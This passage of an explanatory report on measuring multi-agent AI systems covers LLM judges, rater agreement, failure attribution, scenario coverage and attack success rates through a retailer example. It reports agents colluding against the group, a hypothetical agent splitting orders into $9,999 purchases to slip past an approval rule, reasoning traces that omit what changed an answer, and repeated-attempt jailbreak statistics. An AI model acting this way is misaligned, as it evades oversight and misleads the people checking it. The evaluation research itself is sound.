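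It is also weaker when two benchmarks are supposed to measure the same thing. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test resistance to hidden instructions, so they should agree reasonably well, but five models are too few to tell whether they do. If two refusal benchmarks disagree, their developers should at least be able to say how their ideas of refusal differ.

An overall safety score could make sense even if its parts do not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs that need not correlate. Someone could build a safety score for agents in the same way, but would have to justify the choice of parts and their weights without relying on correlations among the parts.

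### Benchmarks for coordination

The benchmarks so far test one model or agent at a time, and we have less evidence about benchmarks for properties of groups. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, developers of multi-agent systems often report gains on benchmarks designed for single agents. These gains may come from extra computing power rather than coordination.

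Differences in benchmark scores may also be noise. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested two ways for agents to share information against a baseline without coordination, using customer service tasks for a retailer, and found no detectable effect. But only 8 to 17 pairs of results were informative, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

*CoCoBench* (2026) scores four abilities separately: dividing tasks, doing steps in the right order, avoiding interference with each other's work and handing work over. Across 897 runs by GPT-5.6-sol, correlations between the four scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.16. This is useful discriminant evidence because the scores are evidently not redundant. But very noisy scores would also correlate weakly, so each score needs to agree with another measure of the same ability.

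If these abilities are so distinct, a single coordination score may hide large differences in how well agents do at each. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that agents did better at handovers, where one agent can start a job and another can finish it a little later, than at tasks that require them to act together. The retailer's agents decide at the same moment, so the retailer could infer little about the consoles from a good handover score.

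The difficulty setting on the same benchmark also made little difference to language models' total scores, which stayed at about 6% on the easy, medium and hard versions. When nearly every team fails, the scores can't be used to tell better teams from worse ones.

### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Theory of mind benchmarks usually ask a model what someone else believes or will do. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns that models may pass or fail such tests for unintended reasons. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. They found that many open-source models were good at prediction but struggled to adapt, even to partners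 with very simple strategies.

This matters for a test that Reid and colleagues propose, in which each agent forecasts what the others will do and a program checks the forecasts. If the ordering agent forecasts a price cut just before the pricing agent raises the price by 250%, the test has found a real defect. But the ordering agent could correctly forecast the increase, pass the test and still order 400 consoles. The retailer should therefore also run the same surge with and without a 10% cap on price rises, and tell the ordering agent each time whether the cap applies. If the agent orders the same number of consoles in both runs, it is not using that information.

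*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on the same 300 tasks in a simulated house, where agents have different private information and can send only a few messages. For example, an agent might have to move an object that only its partner can see. The developers first tested each candidate task by giving every agent all the private information, and rejected the task if the agents still failed. This is a good control because it removes tasks that are hard only because the agents cannot navigate or handle objects.

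On the harder half of the tasks, Google's Gemini-Pro solved 6.7% of tasks but correctly answered 63.3% of questions about its partners' knowledge, counting single attempts for both. The seven models tested answered 45.0% of these questions correctly on average, and none solved any of the harder tasks in all three attempts. This second comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 45.0% does not require three correct answers in a row.

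On the standard tasks, however, Gemini-Pro solved 39.2% of the tasks and answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The developers also generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that models had failed, which makes low success rates likely. The results are good evidence that acting and answering are different, but they do not show that models generally know more about their partners than they can use.

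### Collusion and conformity

The difference between words and actions also matters for collusion, in which some agents secretly work together against the group's goal. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion in two ways. An LLM judge read the agents' messages for signs of it, and a formula compared the group's result with what the group would have achieved if no agents had colluded.

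The two measures sometimes disagreed. Agents planned to collude in their messages but often chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents can also damage the group's result without sending any suspicious messages. A retailer that only read messages would raise false alarms in the first case and miss the damage in the second. Results alone can't identify collusion either, because incompetent agents can do as much damage as colluding ones.

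To measure conformity, Reid and colleagues suggest asking an agent a factual question, showing it made-up answers attributed to its peers, and recording how often it abandons a correct answer. This rate alone would make an indecisive agent look conformist. Suppose an agent abandons 25% of its correct answers when its peers all disagree, but also abandons 20% when simply asked again. Peer disagreement then accounts for only about 5 of the 25 percentage points. The test should also include cases where the peers are right, because otherwise an agent that ignored everyone would get a perfect score.

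## Can failures be identified reliably in agents' logs?

The retailer can find harmful orders in its purchasing records, but the records don't show why the agents placed them. To find out, someone has to read the logs, which contain the agents' messages, their tool calls and the results.

The usual procedure starts with a taxonomy, which lists and defines the types of failure. Raters read the log of each run and label the failures they find. An analyst then divides the number of runs with a given label by the total number of runs and reports the result as a failure rate. Human rating is slow, so analysts often use an LLM judge instead.

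If a judge reads the logs of 1,000 simulated surges and labels 67 of them "agents ignored each other's decisions", the retailer might report that this failure occurs in 6.7% of surges. That figure depends on how often the failure occurs, as well as on how its definition is worded, what the logs contain and how often the judge is wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest check on a rater is the share of runs on which a second rater gives the same label. This is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose an engineer and a buyer each read all 1,000 logs and flag 50 runs. If they agree on 920 runs, their agreement is 92%, but two people who each flagged 5% of runs at random would agree on about 90%.

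Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters flagged runs at random, each at their usual rate. They would then both flag a run 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The engineer and the buyer agreed on only 10 flagged runs, and each flagged 40 that the other passed.

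Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both label every run, and Fleiss' kappa is for three or more. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and for ordered scales such as 1 to 5. No single threshold suits every purpose. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", a convention from behavioural science. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that this convention has no special authority for AI. The paper's own proposed minimum, an alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use, is also a convention.

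### How a judge's errors distort a failure rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of failure-free runs it passes. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the failure really occurs in 2% of the 1,000 runs:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No failure | 49 | 931 | 980 |
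| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true one, and only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) are correct. Most of the flags are wrong because the judge flags 5% of good runs, and good runs far outnumber failures. If the retailer improved the agents enough to cut the true rate tenfold, to 0.2%, the reported rate would fall only to 5.2%.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and their correction works here:

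true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, the correct answer. The formula works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, and if both figures hold for the runs in question. A specificity measured on last year's agents, or on easier logs, may be wrong for these runs.

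When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can greatly change the estimated failure rate. The same 67 flags would imply a true rate of 0.8% if specificity were 94% and 3.1% if it were 96%, so the retailer could not tell whether it had met a 1% limit. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 runs that people have confirmed to be free of the failure.

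It may take less work for people to read all 67 flagged runs and remove the false alarms. They would then only have to estimate how many failures the judge missed among the other 933. If they read 200 of those at random and found no failures, the judge could still plausibly have missed about a dozen, so the true rate would probably lie between 1.8% and 3%.

Kappa also changes with the failure rate. Measured against perfectly correct labels, this judge has a kappa of about 0.40 on the retailer's runs, but it would have a kappa of 0.85 on a sample in which half the runs were failures. Researchers often balance their validation samples so that both labels occur often enough to study, and the resulting kappa is unlikely to hold where failures are rare.

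### Failures that produce no error message

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three general-purpose multi-agent designs with six small or older models and sorted the failures by type. About 75% were silent, meaning that the system finished normally but returned a plausible answer that was incomplete or wrong. Another 16% were empty answers, and only 8% were crashes or timeouts. These shares are approximate, because the labels appear to come from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. Even so, an organisation that searched its logs only for error messages would evidently miss most failures. The retailer's harmful order would also be a silent failure, because the purchasing software would accept it like any other order.

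Ma and colleagues then gave three other judges the final responses, the correct answers and the same definitions of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but disagreed on how it had failed. In one run, the system replied that its tools could not determine a politician's country. One judge classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact.

The judges also missed failures that the text did not show. Some systems produced the correct answer, rejected it and tried again until time ran out. A judge that found the right answer in the history could count such a run as a success. The retailer's logs should therefore record what the agents wrote, along with timeouts, rejected orders and whether a new price reached the shop's website.

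### Do experts agree on why a group failed?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely cited taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Human annotators labelled a small batch of logs, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and then labelled new logs, reaching an average kappa of 0.88. This is good evidence that people who have worked out the definitions together can apply them consistently. A team that only reads the finished definitions may agree less, so an organisation that adopts the taxonomy should measure its own raters' agreement.

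Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave pairs of agents 32 kinds of puzzle, with half of the information going to each agent. Four experts answered four yes-or-no questions about 100 of the runs, and the researchers compared the majority answer with an LLM judge's:

| Question | Agreement among experts (Fleiss' kappa) | Judge and expert majority (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
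| Can every claim be traced to information that either agent stated? | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Did either agent ask its partner for a specific fact? | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Did the agents combine both views before the decisive claim? | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before they finished? | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The experts agreed least about whether claims were traceable, because they differed in how strictly they treated doubtful values in long transcripts. On the first three questions, the judge agreed more with the majority than the experts did with each other. A majority vote is easier to match because it averages out individual differences, so this does not make the judge a better rater than an expert. Half of the sample were failures, so these kappas may not hold in a system that rarely fails.

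The judge found at least two of the four faults in 67% of failed runs and none in 13%. A chart that assigns each failed run a single cause would not show either result.

A fault found in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answered a question over more than one round. They also had a model label 500 successful debates without being shown the outcomes, and it found at least one error in 91% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. Persistent wrong framing, where the group keeps misreading the question, occurred in 60% of the failures but 8% of the successes.

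The retailer should therefore label successful runs too. Suppose the pricing agent ignores a message in 60% of harmful surges. That matters much more if it does so in 8% of harmless surges than in 58%. The raters should not know how each run ended. Pitre and colleagues' taxonomy began with summaries of failed debates, written by a model that had been given the outcomes, so expectation may explain part of the contrast. The same may be true of the diffusion-of-responsibility study, where the labelling model was also given the results.

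Three people labelled 200 of the failed debates. Their agreement, measured by Jaccard overlap, looks high, at 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the narrow ones. Jaccard overlap is the number of labels that two raters both chose divided by the number that either chose, and it doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 95% of the failed debates and failures of consensus in 83%. Two raters who gave every debate only those two labels would agree perfectly without reading any of the debates.

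### Same answer, different reason

The most informative experiment on failure labels tested single models on mathematics problems, not multi-agent systems. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied a failure in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the judge, labelled 2,316 answers by 12 models in 11 languages, and this failure seemed to be the most common in every model.

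The result depended on the order of the failure types. The judge found evidence for several types in half of the 1,546 wrong answers. A program then assigned each answer the first type on its list that had any evidence. When Beesetty tried every order that could change the result, the share of failures assigned to this type ranged from 26% to 76%.

Native speakers of the 11 languages then judged 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer showed this failure (kappa 0.09). When a different speaker of each language labelled the same wrong answers, the two people's labels agreed much better (kappa 0.66 on the 121 answers where both gave a definite label), which suggests that the category wasn't too vague for people to apply.

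The judge's instructions caused most of the disagreement. People had received a slightly narrower definition, an example and a plain yes-or-no question. When the same model was given those instructions, its agreement with the second group of people rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Both groups of people had the same example, so they may have agreed with each other partly because they copied its narrow reading. Still, an organisation whose judge disagrees with its experts should compare the instructions given to each before buying a better model.

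Some of the disagreement exposed a defect in the test. One problem asked what share of some puppies had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted "with spots" for most of the puppies. The official answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, and every model failed. In 32 answers affected by this, the judge found the dropped-detail failure 27 times, while the two groups of people found it 4 and 8 times. If a supplier's catalogue in the retailer's simulation gave the wrong pack size, a judge might similarly blame the ordering agent for a mistake in the test.

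### Which agent was responsible?

After a failure, engineers usually want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent 84 hours looking for this error in the logs of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those cases until all three agreed.

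LLM judges did poorly at matching the experts. GPT-4o was best at identifying the responsible agent when shown the whole log at once (53.5% accuracy) and best at identifying the exact step when shown the log one step at a time (14.2%). Reasoning models of that period were not consistently better. Current models are much stronger and may do better, but these results are a reason to test a judge on this task before relying on it.

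The judges' results were more useful when totalled across runs. For the one system with enough logs to compare, all three methods attributed the most failures to the same agent as the experts did. An engineer could use these totals to decide which agent to examine first, even though the judges were often wrong about individual runs.

The definition itself works badly for the consoles because it assumes that agents take turns, while the ordering and pricing agents act at the same moment. Either a smaller order or a lower price would have prevented the loss, so under this definition the blame would fall on whichever agent's action reached the log first, even if only by a second. For a failure like this one, "the two agents did not share their plans" is a better label than the name of either agent.

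*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asked the agents in a system to identify which of them caused a failure. Each agent reviewed its own work and then voted in private. With three models on three sets of failures, these votes always beat a single judge using the same model, by up to 50 percentage points. But when the agents read each other's reviews before voting, they tended to agree on one agent, often the wrong one, and letting them question one another did not correct this. Raters, whether models or people, should therefore label runs separately before discussing them.

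The scoring may have favoured the votes over the single judge. The program that combined the votes selected exactly as many components as were at fault in each case, whereas the single judge's answer was scored unchanged. Someone investigating a real loss would not know that number in advance.

### An agent's explanation may be wrong

Raters often rely on the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, because it seems to explain the action. But the model generates this reasoning too, and the action doesn't necessarily follow from it. Training that mainly rewards good results gives a model little incentive to describe accurately how it reached them.

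Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, evidently because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These percentages may not apply to a current group of agents, since both models are now old and were tested individually, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can omit what changed the answer.

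Agents can also misreport what they have seen. In one of Sun and colleagues' puzzles, an agent sent its partner a list of positions where it said it saw walls. Several of those walls were not on its own map, because it had swapped rows and columns. The partner never questioned the list, and the errors affected the route they agreed on. A rater who read only the messages would have no reason to doubt the list, so logs need to include each agent's inputs.

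Engineers can test an agent's explanation by changing the supposed cause. If the ordering agent writes that it bought 400 consoles because of the forecast, engineers can rerun the surge many times with a much lower forecast. If the agent keeps ordering about 400, the forecast was not the reason. This takes longer than reading the log but gives much better evidence.

A judge's explanations also need checking. In *Measurement Without Validity*, three language models had to quote the sentence that supported each label they gave to a research paper, and 8–10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper, an error that a simple program can catch.

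### How often do researchers check their raters?

Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* surveys 55 papers on evaluating agents in general, including the papers those models labelled. Of the 55 papers, 26 (47%) report no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, and five involved no rating, so 47% is not an estimate for the whole field.

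Caban and the three models agreed well about which statistic each paper reported (alpha 0.83), but much less about whether that statistic was suitable (0.54). The survey's finding that 80% of the papers used unsuitable, incomplete or no statistics depends on these judgements of suitability. The four raters' individual figures for that share ranged from 61% to 84%.

As in the mathematics study, raters agree about facts they can look up but disagree about interpretations. The retailer should therefore count harmful orders from its purchasing records and use labels from the logs mainly to investigate causes. Before reporting how often a particular cause occurs, it needs to show that separate raters can recognise that cause.

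But a fixed rule can be perfectly reliable and still wrong, like the program that counted agreeable messages. Caban gives the example of a program that checks whether an answer contains the word "Paris" and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." In a study by Gurram that Caban cites, a rule of this kind agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.05, compared with 0.57 for a single LLM judge, 0.43 for three judges together, and 0.84 between two people.

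### Does validity multiply?

Caban also proposes a formula for the combined effect of problems at different stages of an evaluation:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the test tasks match the intended ability, V₂ is how well simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is how well raters agree with an independent reference. If the three values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the total is at most their product, 0.42. Caban calls the formula a heuristic and a "conceptual bound", not a theorem, and says it assumes the stages fail independently.

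The formula usefully shows that three moderate problems can combine into a serious one, but its result has no clear meaning. V₁ compares two distributions of tasks, V₂ is a correlation and V₃ is an agreement coefficient, so they have no common unit. V₃ can also change with how common failures are in the sample, even if the judge stays the same. The retailer's judge had a kappa of 0.85 on a balanced sample and 0.40 on one where failures were rare, which would roughly halve the supposed validity.

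As with a chain of agents, multiplying the V values would work only if the errors were independent, even if each V were the share of cases a stage handles correctly. If three stages are each right on 80% of cases, the product is 51%, but the whole process could be right on anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how much the errors overlap. The product is therefore not a reliable upper limit. Caban is right that bias shared by models from one company can make the estimates for each stage too high, but shared errors can also make the product too low.

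Errors can also cancel out. If a simulation makes failures half as common as they really are and a judge reports twice as many as it should, the resulting rate is correct by accident. No one should trust that result, but the retailer cannot learn from a single validity score which stage to repair. Caban could not calculate the total for any of the five benchmark setups in the paper, because four use fixed rules with no second rater and nobody has published a suitable check of the fifth. The retailer would learn more by estimating how far each stage could shift the failure rate, and in which direction.

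### Calibrating a judge

Calibration should start with two people who know the business. They independently label the same runs using written instructions, and can mark a run "unclear" or give it several labels. If they disagree often, the definition needs work, because nobody can tell whether a judge is applying it correctly. Once they agree well enough, they settle the remaining cases together, and those labels become the standard for the judge.

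The judge then gets the same instructions and information. The retailer should test it on runs that nobody used while writing the instructions, since a prompt can easily overfit the examples its author worked from. If real failures are scarce, people can read extra runs that the judge flagged, but the analyst has to give those runs less weight when calculating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Otherwise the judge will seem to catch more failures than it does. The retailer should also check whether changing the order of the categories changes the results, and read the individual runs when the judge and the people disagree mostly in one direction.

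The retailer can keep a few hundred labelled runs and have the judge score them again whenever the judge's model or instructions change. This takes little work and will show whether the judge has changed, but not whether it still works on new agents, which may fail in ways that the old runs do not contain. People have to label a fresh sample when the agents' models, instructions, tools or language change. They should also label one from time to time when nobody has deliberately changed anything, because customers and suppliers will still have changed. Each sample should include some runs that the judge passed.

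## Do the tests cover enough situations, and enough runs?

Even a perfect judge can score only the runs that someone has collected. The retailer has to choose which situations to simulate, then run them often enough to see rare failures. More runs can't make up for missing situations. For example, ten thousand simulated surges in which every delivery arrives on time give no evidence about how the system handles late deliveries.

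### Why nobody can list every situation

An agent's behavior depends on what has happened so far, so it may change considerably after several rounds of interaction. In one hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a stock agent tries to keep products available and a cash agent tries to reduce the money tied up in stock. The stock agent increases its orders, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, so the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for anything over $10,000. Finally, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999, which a test that stopped after two moves would have missed.

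The number of possible histories grows very quickly. If each of ten messages can take five meaningfully different forms, about 9.8 million conversations are possible. Adding agents increases the number further, since three agents form 3 pairs and ten form 45. If any of the ten agents may be offline, 1,023 different groups of at least one agent could be running.

Many of these histories must lead to the same order, so the retailer doesn't need to test them all. But unlike a tester of the old reordering program, it can't tell in advance which ones are equivalent.

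### Where does the system end?

The retailer also has to decide what to include in the system it tests. The order-splitting failure depends on the approval rule, so a test of the two agents without that rule could not have produced it. Reid and colleagues want a simulation to include the agents' environment, the software that connects them and the controls that limit them.

A narrow test of the retailer's system might include only the three agents. A wider one would add the employee who approves large orders, the suppliers and the customers. Suppose a supplier rations consoles during a craze, and the ordering agent learns to order twice what it needs. This can't happen in a test where the supplier always delivers in full. But a wider test also has more simulated people and companies, each of which may behave unrealistically.

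No boundary is correct for every purpose. A reasonable rule is to include anything that reacts to the agents' decisions and could greatly change the loss, and to list whatever the test replaces with fixed inputs.

The boundary should also include the agents' settings. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five settings of a coding agent that had to operate specialist scientific models. In their main experiments, the information the agent received affected its scores more than the size of its language model did. A risk claim that names only the model therefore doesn't identify what the retailer tested.

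### A small scenario grid

The retailer can start by choosing a few factors and a few settings for each:

| Factor | Settings in the grid | Some of what the grid leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Size of surge | 50% or 300% | Two crazes at once, or one that ends before the delivery |
| Deliveries | On time or three weeks late | A supplier that sends half the order |
| Forecast | Reaches both other agents, only the ordering agent or only the pricing agent | A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten |
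| Agents running | All three, or all but the pricing agent | A customer's agent that haggles over prices |
| History | Fresh start or three months of trading | Three months that included an earlier overstock |

This gives 48 combinations, or 1,440 runs at 30 runs each. Another factor with three settings would triple both numbers. Testers of ordinary software often save work by running just enough combinations to include every pair of settings at least once, which here takes only six. But those six could easily miss the overfull warehouse, which requires three settings at once: a 300% surge, a forecast that reaches both agents and a working pricing agent.

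The right-hand column is harder to complete because it contains only what someone has thought of. A language model can help to extend it. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. GPT-5.4 then wrote 100 more for each kind, of which filtering kept 60, giving 1,072 scenarios in total. Each scenario puts a single agent under pressure from a simulated user, for at most four turns in the main tests, so these scenarios would be a poor way to find order-splitting between two agents. GPT-5.4 also played the user and served as the main judge, so a kind of failure that it overlooks could be missing at every stage, although Jia and colleagues checked its judgements against other models and people.

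Across 12 agents, an average of 47.1% of these episodes were unsafe. Every kind of risk has the same number of scenarios, however often it occurs in practice, so this average doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave at work. The retailer's grid also gives rare and common scenarios equal weight. Suppose the agents place a harmful order in 10% of runs with a 300% surge and 0.1% of runs with a 50% surge. The average over the grid is about 5%. If only one real surge in 20 is 300% and the rest are 50%, the rate over real surges is about 0.6%. The retailer has to weight each scenario by how often it expects that scenario to occur, which is also an estimate.

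### 194,955 questions and none about coordination

Public benchmarks can have much larger gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* takes its main example of poor content validity from *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. The categories were 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists as relevant to systemic risk. One question could belong to several categories.

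| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

Averaged over the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned the two categories that matter most for groups of agents.

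*Measurement Without Validity* goes too far in extending the zeros to all public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues studied six benchmarks, mostly made up of exam-style questions, which shouldn't be expected to test how agents coordinate. Five of the six came from documents that large developers had published about their models, so the result shows that some of the most common public evidence in 2025 had no bearing on how agents deal with each other. Other benchmarks, such as the *Colosseum* study of collusion, do test this.

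The large numbers also overstate coverage, because the categories are broad. Any wrong answer to a factual exam question counted as a hallucination, so one general knowledge test supplied over 88,000 of them. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories into four broad risks, 88.2% of the questions counted towards "harmful manipulation", because that risk included hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions concerned the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

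*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) covers the same four risks more deliberately, with 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks. Its developers still had to judge which benchmarks gave the clearest evidence about each risk.

### Red teaming finds failures but not their frequency

Some failures are too rare for testers to wait for them to happen. Reid and colleagues recommend red teaming for these, since testers can withhold information from one agent, cut off a communication channel or add an agent that malfunctions. If the retailer's red team causes a harmful order in 12 of 40 attempts, it has found between one and 12 ways to cause such an order. The 30% success rate doesn't estimate how often surges will lead to one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof".

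The retailer can sometimes turn such a result into a frequency. Suppose a garbled forecast leads to a harmful order in 30% of runs, and records show that one forecast in 500 is garbled. Garbled forecasts then add 0.06 percentage points to the failure rate. The calculation doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because attackers will use a weakness more often once they know about it. A red team that finds nothing may also not have tried hard enough.

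### When can attack success rates be compared?

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that their attacks achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. Testers need a threat model to define the quantity. It specifies the attackers' goals, what they can do and what counts as success. For the measurements to be valid, the test prompts have to represent those goals and the judge has to apply the definition of success correctly.

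In one example, a study of jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the two rates measure different things. The new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and sent the most promising one to the judge. The older method spent 500 steps improving its prompt but generated only one response at the end.

If an attack works with probability p and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

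1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an old model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. They used no jailbreak, but chose a setting that makes responses very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods achieved 88% in about 50 attempts, though that study used a different judge.

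Testers need to record results separately for each request, because an average success rate isn't enough to predict the effect of repetition. If every request works 1% of the time, 50 attempts raise the chance that a given request works at least once to 39%. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average is also 1%, but repeated attempts don't make any more requests work.

Whether to test one attempt or 50 depends on the threat. If a dishonest supplier can send the ordering agent 50 emails before anybody notices, the retailer should test 50. The risk of an accident also grows with the number of surges. If each surge has a 0.4% chance of causing a harmful order, and the retailer has 40 independent surges a year, the chance of at least one harmful order that year is about 15%.

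An attack success rate can also be invalid if some of the test prompts aren't clearly harmful. One of the 160 requests labelled harmful asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

A judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If it catches 76% of successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, it reports a success rate of 46%. If it catches 90% of successes on the second and wrongly counts 30% of failures, it reports 60%. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system.

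### What do 30 clean runs prove?

Suppose the retailer fixes the cause of its four harmful orders, tests the new version in 30 simulated surges and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the agents complete 30 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on their failure rate is about 9.5%. If they failed more often than that, 30 clean runs would happen less than one time in 20. For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

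| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing any failure if the true rate is 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 33% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |

Thirty clean runs would therefore not show that the fix had worked, because the old version, with a failure rate of 0.4%, would have had an 89% chance of passing all thirty. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer needs about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs if one of them fails. These figures account only for chance within the simulation and include no safety factor for its differences from the real shop.

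The limits also assume that the retailer tests only one version. Suppose engineers try ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and keep the first to complete 30 clean runs. Any one of these versions has less than a 5% chance of passing, consistent with the 95% limit, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 35%. The retailer can avoid this problem by retesting the chosen version on new runs.

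### Nine agents in 30 runs are not 270 tests

A test of nine agents in 30 runs produces 270 logs, one for each agent in each run. The agents in a run read the same messages and react to each other's decisions, so if one of them spreads a bad forecast, several logs will show the same problem. Treating the logs as 270 independent results would wrongly lower the upper limit from 9.5% to 1.1%.

When the retailer averages over logs, for example to find the share of agents that ignored a message, it can apply Kohli's formula for the effective number of votes from correlated models to each run. If logs from the same run have a correlation of 0.5, nine of them give as much information about the average as 1.8 independent logs, so the 270 logs are equivalent to about 54 independent ones.

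A harmful order is an outcome of the whole system, so each run gives one result and the sample size is 30. The run is the right unit of analysis even if the retailer cares about individual agents, because only a new run gives the agents a fresh chance to go wrong.

Runs aren't always independent either. If the retailer repeats ten surges 100 times each, and results from the same surge correlate at just 0.1, then by the same formula the 1,000 runs give only as much information as about 92 independent ones. The retailer would learn more from 500 different surges with two runs each. It must also clear the agents' memory between runs, or restore the same saved memory each time, because otherwise one bad decision could influence every later run.

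### How much do identical runs differ?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily be luck. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

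Setting the temperature to zero did not solve the problem. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each word, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. In practice, tiny rounding differences can change a word, and agents' runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Even if a temperature of zero made runs identical, the retailer would see only one of the ways the agents might behave.

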